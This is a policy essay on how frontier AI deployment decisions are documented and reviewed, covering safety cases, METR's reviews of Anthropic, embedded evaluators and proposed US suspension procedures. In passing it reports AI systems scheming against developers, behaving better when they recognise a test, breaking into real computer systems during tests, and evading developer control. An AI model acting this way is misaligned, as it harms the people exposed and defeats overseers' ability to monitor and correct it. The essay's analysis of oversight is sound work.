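Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must submit a model report when they put a model on the market. The largest American developers except Meta have signed at least the code's safety chapter. In the report, a developer must justify why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision, including any influence from outsiders. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In some cases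 it may file the complete report up to 15 working days late, but it must still file an interim report with its reasons for proceeding by the original deadline.

On paper this is the best of the existing models for written reasons. But the report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the developer needs to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. So an outside objector may never see the reasons she wants to challenge.

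Safety cases supply the argument that connects test results to a conclusion. However, OpenAI's September proposal is about continuing a training run rather than releasing a model. Even a safety case for a release would need additions before it could serve as a written decision, because an argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use can leave out the options the executives rejected.

### An outside review of a safety case

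In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders can do with a published safety case. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals the model's developer didn't intend. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. It said that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and where it is running) to do so, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one.

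Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began, and could comment on their draft at the end. From this they could not establish:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research
- how much damage counted as "severe harm"
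- whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android
- who would oversee the model, and how quickly they could stop it
- how much risk remained from the weaknesses that DeepMind had itself listed.

Anthropic (2025) avoided the first of these problems in a pilot risk report by stating that its policy did not yet depend on the report.

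The reviewers still found a weak step in the argument. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and concluded that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital mistakenly sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because people at both companies already had access to important systems and the usual checks failed.

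The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but Knight Capital's loss is too small to meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires at least $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and even CrowdStrike might not meet that standard. The reviewers and DeepMind may therefore have been arguing about different scales of harm, which a definition in the safety case would have prevented.

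Barrett and colleagues also judged that the tests moderately supported DeepMind's claim that Gemini performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported its claim that Gemini lacked the relevant abilities in real use. The tests couldn't distinguish a model that lacks information about its situation from one that has the information but fails to act on it.

These criticisms should be discounted somewhat. The reviewers set out to show that the model was unsafe, to balance the authors' natural bias, and they applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests. Their findings show how much the paper would need to add before anyone could rely on it to approve a model.

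They recommend that developers identify the decision that a safety case supports, define the system and its users, and say which parts of the argument are weakest and which changes would invalidate it. Reviewers should get test designs, representative logs and examples of failures. The organisation should be named as the author, partly because colleagues find it hard to give and take criticism of each other's work.

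If the reviewers had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have remanded the case early, rejecting it and asking for the missing information before spending months on it. A three-month review that began with Opus 4.8 on May 28 would have ended only four days before Fable 5.1 came out, and Fable 5 would have been released during the review.

### A specimen decision for Model X

The decision itself can be short if the tests are in the record behind it. This example uses an invented model and invented results:

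> On March 3 we approved Model X, version 2.1, for paying customers on our own servers. We did not approve internal research use or publication of the weights. Our policy forbids a release that gives novices substantially more help with biological weapons than the internet does. In our planning test, 6 of 60 novices succeeded with the internet alone, 18 of 60 with the unfiltered model and 7 of 60 with the filtered model. We did not test laboratory work. We therefore rely on the filter. Outside experts attacked it for 40 hours and got past it twice, and we fixed both gaps. Our head of biology disputes that the filter is strong enough and wants 400 hours of testing. We disagree, because novices lack the skill for such attacks. We rejected a two-month delay and a release to vetted customers only, because hospitals need the model now. The filter must stay on for every customer. We will reopen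 this decision if anyone gets past the filter again or if we change the model. We removed the wording of both attacks because others could copy it, but outside evaluators may read it.

A reviewer can calculate from this that 60 people per group are too few to settle the question. The filtered group did better than the internet group by less than 2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse to about 13 points better. The model might therefore give no extra help, or it might let about 13 more novices in every hundred succeed.

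She can also see that the company's answer to its head of biology is flawed. The company argues that novices lack the skill to attack the filter, yet it removed the wording of the attacks because others could copy it. If an expert published a new attack, a novice might only have to paste it in. The reviewer can send the decision back and ask the company to give some novices a working attack and see whether they can use it.

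The company could have written this instead:

> After extensive testing, we concluded that Model X, with its robust safeguards, meets our safety standards. We considered a wide range of views and alternatives, and we will continue to monitor the model closely.

Every word of it might be true, but the reviewer wouldn't learn that the release depends on one filter or that the head of biology objected. The New York zoning board's decision had the same problem when it repeated the words of the ordinance. As in that case, the reviewer should send the decision back for proper reasons, and the time this takes shouldn't count against her deadline.

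A redaction could do as much damage. Suppose the company published the longer version but removed "40 hours" and "twice" for security reasons. The reviewer would know that the head of biology had objected to the filter, but not whether the objection was good. Removing the wording of the attacks would do much less harm, since the reviewer could follow the dispute without it.

Real redactions vary in the same way. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February Risk Report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell even what the subject was. In the August report, Anthropic removed its whole account of one incident. Claude's published review of the draft describes that incident as among the most informative about the model's alignment. According to The Next Web, Claude also argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms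 fair.

### Secrets

Some reasons contain secrets. For example, a description of how a filter fails could help an attacker. Anthropic's policy gives a non-exhaustive list of grounds for redaction: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic discloses that each redaction exists and tries to justify it briefly, though often in very general terms. The intellectual property ground is the easiest to apply too broadly, because it includes any confidential business information.

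The usual solution is to write two versions. In a full external review, Anthropic removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then comment publicly on whether the other redactions were reasonable and whether any of them affects their disagreements with the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that the public couldn't read. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer at least disclose that the withheld evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

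American criminal courts have a stricter standard for classified evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary only if the defendant can defend himself about as well with the summary as with the original. A similar rule for AI would allow a summary only if readers could judge the company's conclusion about as well from the summary as from the original. For Anthropic's missing incident, that would probably have meant publishing what the model did without the technical details.

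Nobody outside a company can be sure it has disclosed every redaction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thinks slightly better of Anthropic because of what it revealed in August, but only on the assumption that it isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". An evaluator with access to the company's files could check that assumption.

### Boilerplate

People write defensively when they expect a challenge. American agencies must publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a major project, and opponents often sue over what the statement left out. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that the final statements averaged 661 pages. A developer's lawyers would have the same incentive to cover every topic and admit as little as possible. They would particularly dislike the passage on dissent, because anyone harmed by the model could quote it in court.

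American aviation law offers a partial answer to that fear. Litigants cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but they can still use the factual material behind them. A statute could similarly protect the dissent section of a deployment decision while leaving the test results admissible. But victims would then lose some of their best evidence that the company had known of the danger.

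Page limits would also help, as long as the detailed evidence stays in the record. Another option is to require specifics that standard phrases can't supply, such as a test result, the name of the most important safeguard, or an event that would reopen the decision. Reviewers can also compare decisions, since a paragraph that would fit another model equally well probably explains little about the one under review.

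For a small update, a company could write just one paragraph on what changed and why an earlier decision still applies, much as Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with a stronger model it had already assessed. The paragraph should cite the earlier decision by date. If that decision later proves wrong, as part of Anthropic's February assessment did, the company can then find every approval that relied on it and reopen them together.

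## Review by outside evaluators

A company's dated record of its reasons for a deployment decision is of little use until someone who had no part in writing it checks whether the reasons hold up. A few outside organisations have begun to do this for frontier AI, mainly METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report. None of them can block a release. They read what the company gives them, and if they disagree with it, they can publish only as much of their objection as their terms with the company allow.

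### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a chapter on external review. Anthropic calls such review an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it, and mostly promises to "work toward" it. A review is compulsory only if a Risk Report meets two conditions.

The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progresses twice as fast as it did without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if a normal year's gains from more computing power and better methods equal a ninefold increase in computing power, making two years' progress in one would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

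The report must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted, but Anthropic itself determines whether a model is highly capable. Regardless of that determination, the Trust can request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, although the review may be private.

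Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need to know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and they need reasons to be candid. An organisation whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies doesn't qualify. The organisation, the people working on the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people must not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

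The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, who normally receive it after the executives have approved it. Anthropic then asks them for public comments within 30 days. The comments may therefore arrive five weeks after the board first saw the report, when customers may have been using the models for months. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may later require this. The directors would then have an independent opinion to read alongside the company's own.

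A full review must assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, address the redactions, identify the key claims the reviewer disputes, and suggest ways to reduce the risk further. The report's key claims include Anthropic's explanation of why the benefits of its models justify their risks, so the reviewer can argue that the company should not have gone ahead. She may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what she likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated her during the review.

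### What METR found

The reviews began with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic published the report together with an internal review and one from METR. For its review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

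The next report covered the same danger in Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR had the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) mainly disputed how much Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect. The assessment tests whether the model pursues aims of its own, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended investigating both problems further, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible.

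METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release wouldn't have had that evidence, and gathering it exposed people to the risk.

In May 2026, METR was harsher about the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that people are bad at estimating such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

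METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. An American court reviewing an agency's decision in the same position would have had to send it back under *Chenery*, because the agency had not itself given the reasons that justified the decision.

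Both reviews led to revisions. METR also reviewed the revisions, but advised readers to rely on its reviews of the original texts. Anthropic lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes between its February and August reports. The current threshold covers a doubling of progress that falls well short of full automation, which would address METR's last objection, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

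In August, Anthropic stated that its models had not yet doubled the pace of progress and invited METR to check, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). By the autumn METR had much more evidence to review, and it spent 11 weeks on internal test scores, training data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

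In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

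Crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for compulsory external review, and Anthropic has tied its most ambitious security and monitoring plans to it. But METR's opinion doesn't trigger the review or the plans, because Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a separate company analysis within weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

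Outsiders can't settle the disagreement either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive about the cause of the speed-up. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than they should have to.

The reviews of the August report also came late. METR published one 67 days after the report and the other after 83 days. In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Criticism this late can improve the next report, but it can't affect releases that have already happened.

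### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who reviews a finished report mostly sees what its writers thought to include. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for what they left out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses have long had outside inspectors on site.

In the first trial in AI, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the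 analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Preparing documents for an outsider can expose a mistake. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR had not found anything at that point. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

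In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanent embedded evaluators. The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible later in the talks, according to a person familiar with them, and on October 15 it announced an arrangement with three levels of access:

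| Level | What the evaluator gets | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

METR has the third level. Six of its employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but can insist on narrowly defined redactions.

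These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and they kept all their conclusions. But readers can't tell from a published review how often vetoes have blocked others.

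SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. That chapter reveals that the bioweapon filters didn't run on the contractor platforms for eleven months, which The Next Web considers the August report's most serious disclosure. Yet SecureBio is still on the first level, which gives it the weakest right to publish. Anthropic's policy gives reviewers much more freedom in a full external review, but no full review was required. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio better terms afterwards.

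### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi collected the terms from OpenAI and the assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
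| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

In one outside review, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine training data, unreleased models and the records of monitoring systems. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo has heard from staff, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

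Critics responded that this isn't what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read employees' internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees show evaluators what they have overlooked. Thezvi adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was a main purpose of embedding evaluators.

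Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. The three may have a grievance, but they also knew better than most people how OpenAI deals with outside investigators. Thezvi reports that the company had accused them of sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. Whether or not the accusation was fair, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

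OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group and can obtain formal statements about what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for safety claims.

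Even if Ahmad's description is accurate, the critics would still be right about the promise. An assessor whose access stops at one training run usually can't follow up on something odd the way an employee can. The best sign of a change is a plan for Transluce to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, when it would also learn how OpenAI uses test results to decide on releases. That would be the first of these assessments to look at a deployment decision directly.

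### Auditors in the Accord and in state law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies pledged to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as partly fulfilling this pledge, and thezvi finds that plausible. But an auditor of internal controls would normally check whether the company's procedures work as described, while the four assessors are mostly studying the models and the tests.

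State law is firmer but narrower. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Those requirements include publishing a safety framework that explains how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could report that a company had broken the law by omitting this explanation. But a company that met every requirement could pass the audit even if it then released a dangerous model because its executives misjudged the evidence.

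California's current law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices and gives public bodies the means to check what they claim, as Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains with twelve co-authors. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the people who do the checking:

- **SB 813**, as first introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits. A certifier would have judged whether the developer had dealt with a model's risks acceptably, which is close to examining the decision to release it. But certification was optional, and a developer could have released a model without it.
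- **AB 1405**, in its 2025 form, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and let the public report misconduct by them. It regulated auditors, so it examined neither a developer's decision nor its compliance with a policy.

A compliance audit is still worth having because it would probably catch a case like Microsoft's test in India, where nobody brought the release to the board that was supposed to approve it. It would help much less with a release that went through every step and was still a mistake.

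### Whether this amounts to an appeal

External review of AI lacks two things an appeal needs: someone who is entitled to start it and a reviewer who can change the result. Under Anthropic's policy, either the company starts a review or the Trust requests one. OpenAI agrees to the scope of each engagement before it begins. A biologist who thinks a new model is too helpful with pathogens can write to METR or SecureBio, but she can't oblige them to investigate, and they may not have access to the evidence they would need.

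Most of the reviews also come after the release. The exceptions are tests shortly before launch, such as METR's evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which appear in METR's list of its own work. These tests measure what the model can do but don't assess whether the company's reasons for releasing it are good enough. METR published its summary on Opus 5.5 on launch day, so nobody else had time to act on it beforehand.

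Embedded evaluators have the advantage of seeing a model while only the company is using it. METR's study of the pace of progress covered three Anthropic models that were stronger than anything available to the public. No outsider knew enough about those models to appeal against their internal deployment.

Developers don't have to answer their reviewers. Anthropic's policy requires it to share a Risk Report and ask for comments, but doesn't require it to reply or to reconsider anything in response. McCandlish's reply to METR on social media was voluntary. If the two sides still disagree, the public has two documents with different conclusions, and the company decides alone what to do.

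The error formula gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the benefit of review. In the first invented example, a reviewer who could reverse decisions reduced the share of wrong ones from 10% to 5.3%. Suppose she can only advise, and the company follows a third of her advice, whether it is right or wrong. Both q and r then fall to a third of their old values, so 8.4% of decisions end up wrong and the review brings only a third of its earlier benefit.

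A real company wouldn't follow advice at random, though. It would more readily correct a miscounted survey than withdraw a model that earns billions. We can't tell from the published reviews how Anthropic would respond to advice to withdraw such a model, because in March, May and November METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator with good access concludes that a model should not have been released.

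The reviews have some effect even without formal power. Anthropic revised its reports after METR's criticism, and its staff found a fourth break-in while preparing to share files. Employees and journalists can also use a critical review to put pressure on the company. A good referee's report on a scientific paper has similar effects, but here the company can publish before the reviewers have finished.

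### Taking a serious concern further

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, proposed a way to deal with unresolved disagreements in September 2026. It works in steps:

1. The company makes one senior employee formally responsible for considering the evaluators' findings and overseeing its response.
2. The company publishes a list of the recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and reports on its progress.
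3. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Trust.
4. If a particularly serious concern remains unresolved after that, it goes to an appropriate government body.

They also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and to get any information they ask for, unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. They would leave the fourth step until these assessments are better established.

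The second step would give evaluators the answer they can't currently demand. The third would probably matter more, because a board can overrule its chief executive. Anthropic's directors and trustees already receive criticisms from colleagues who work for the same executives. An evaluator who could write to them directly before a release would give them an independent reason to stop it. The fourth step would achieve something only if the government body could act on what it learned.

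The steps would work only if the evaluators' contracts allowed them. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless the company confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. That may be fair for a public report, since staff can be mistaken and outsiders can misunderstand them, but it would be a bad rule for a confidential letter to the board, which could question the employee itself. A contract could set separate rules for the two, and a deadline for each step so that a company couldn't keep a concern "under discussion" until after the launch.

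As long as access is voluntary, some companies might share less with an evaluator who can report them to the government. The same worry applies to public reports, but Anthropic gave METR more access after METR's critical reviews in March and May than it had before.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

Both companies currently choose their own evaluators, and Reuters notes that experts see this as a problem for evaluators' independence. A company could pick a friendly evaluator, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

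METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, so it can displease a developer without losing income. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Scripps News reports that the companies give METR access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Without access to unreleased models and internal data, METR couldn't do its most important work, however much money it had.

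Goodfire looks less independent. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that might one day be sold to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to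 repeat some of the measurements. The auditors chosen by the plants often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

Frontier AI developers can copy parts of this. They could pay into a fund run by a public body or an independent board, which could choose the evaluator and pay the same fee whatever the result. Repeat measurements would be harder because few people outside the companies can do the work, but a second team could rerun a sample of the tests. Anthropic's requirement that the Trust approve its reviewers is a step toward independent selection, though the Trust can only accept or reject candidates Anthropic proposes.

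Randomly assigning evaluators wouldn't achieve much while there are hardly any organisations to assign. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI this year, so if it has a blind spot, both companies' reviews may share it. People also move between evaluators and developers. Of those who helped produce *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. An evaluator's contract could bar its staff from joining the developer for a year or two after a review, but in such a small field that might discourage some of the best candidates from becoming evaluators.

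## Government orders to stop a model, and appeals against them

An outside evaluator who thinks a company should stop using a model can write to the company's board or publish a review, but only a public authority or a court can order the company to stop. The US government gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, though there was no published procedure for doing so. Two draft laws would create one. They differ on whether a government department or a judge should decide first, and therefore on whether the model keeps running during the dispute.

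### Voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026). It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a president couldn't create such a requirement without a statute. She suspects that companies take part because refusing would leave them worse off.

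The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so developers can't look up which abilities make a model subject to review, when the 30 days begin, what would extend them, or what happens when they end. All of these questions came up when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer. OpenAI gave approved organisations access two weeks before the wider release, and nobody published the criteria for approving them.

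A developer in a voluntary review has nothing to appeal against, because the officials don't owe it a decision. The New York applicant whose inspector wouldn't decide either way was better off, because she could ask a court to make him decide. If officials in a voluntary review object to a model and the company releases it anyway, the public may never hear of the objection.

### The June 2026 suspension

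Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped Anthropic's two strongest models by other means. According to Anthropic's dates, reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the company cut off access on June 12, the government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and customers could use the models again on July 1.

The order's legal basis was export control. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even within the United States, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic also cut off Americans, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality in the 90 minutes it had.

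The government gave no public explanation, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted at the time. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the order was right. It may have prevented something serious, or officials may have misread a test result.

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the courts' usual review of agency action, including the *State Farm* test. A company can generally appeal to a more senior official in the same department, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless that official suspends it. In court, the company would have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the department's powers.

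The government eventually lifted its own restrictions. De Mooy points out that the shutdown also affected every organisation that had built on the models. Hospitals and banks learned without warning that an official could cut off an important supplier, and they had no published procedure for getting it back.

### A closed list of outcomes

De Mooy accepts that officials may review powerful models before release, and that some of their test methods should stay secret. She proposes that every review end in one of five ways:

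- the developer may proceed
- it may proceed with conditions
- it may deploy the model to a limited group
- it must wait for a fixed time while officials gather more evidence
- it must accept a restriction under a legal power that the government identifies.

Officials would explain each decision in writing, citing published standards. A developer that disagreed would get the evidence and reasoning, apart from narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to another government authority. If the deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model.

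The list would require officials to make a decision that someone can review. They could leave a case undecided only for a fixed time and a stated purpose. Allowing release by default when officials miss the deadline is riskier. It protects companies from an endless review, but an understaffed office that missed its deadline would let a dangerous model through unless it had another legal power to stop it.

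De Mooy calls these the minimum rights that regulated companies have in every other field, including export controls. She seems to overstate the rights available under export controls, where appeals normally stay inside the department. Under her proposal, only the developer could appeal, so if officials wrongly cleared a model, the people it put at risk would still have no way to object.

### The FRONTIER Act

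U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more detailed procedure in July 2026. Section 8 of their *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model.

The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

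- giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

An order can be narrow. For the invented Model X, the Secretary could forbid the company only from running the model without its filter. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models that the company trains largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could retrain the model slightly and release it under a new name.

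#### Two orders, one after the other

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing. A final order requires a full written finding that states its factual basis and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must also apply them to the model and attach the result.

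The longest possible timetable looks like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order from day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

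A provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day is therefore bound for at most 37 days unless the Secretary issues a final order. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A final order can last for years, but the Secretary must make a new finding about the current risk every 90 days.

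Each order must also state what would end it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to fix it. The developer can apply for the order to end early, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If Anthropic had been able to apply on June 12 and had done so that day, it would have been due an answer by June 26, four days before the government lifted the export controls.

#### The hearing and the court

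The hearing is an internal review, since the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary picks would examine the Secretary's own order. But it compares well with Britain's mandatory reconsideration because it has a deadline, the developer sees everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court may cancel the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so a judge must uphold a well-explained order even if they would have decided differently. Either side can then appeal to the court of appeals in Washington within 30 days.

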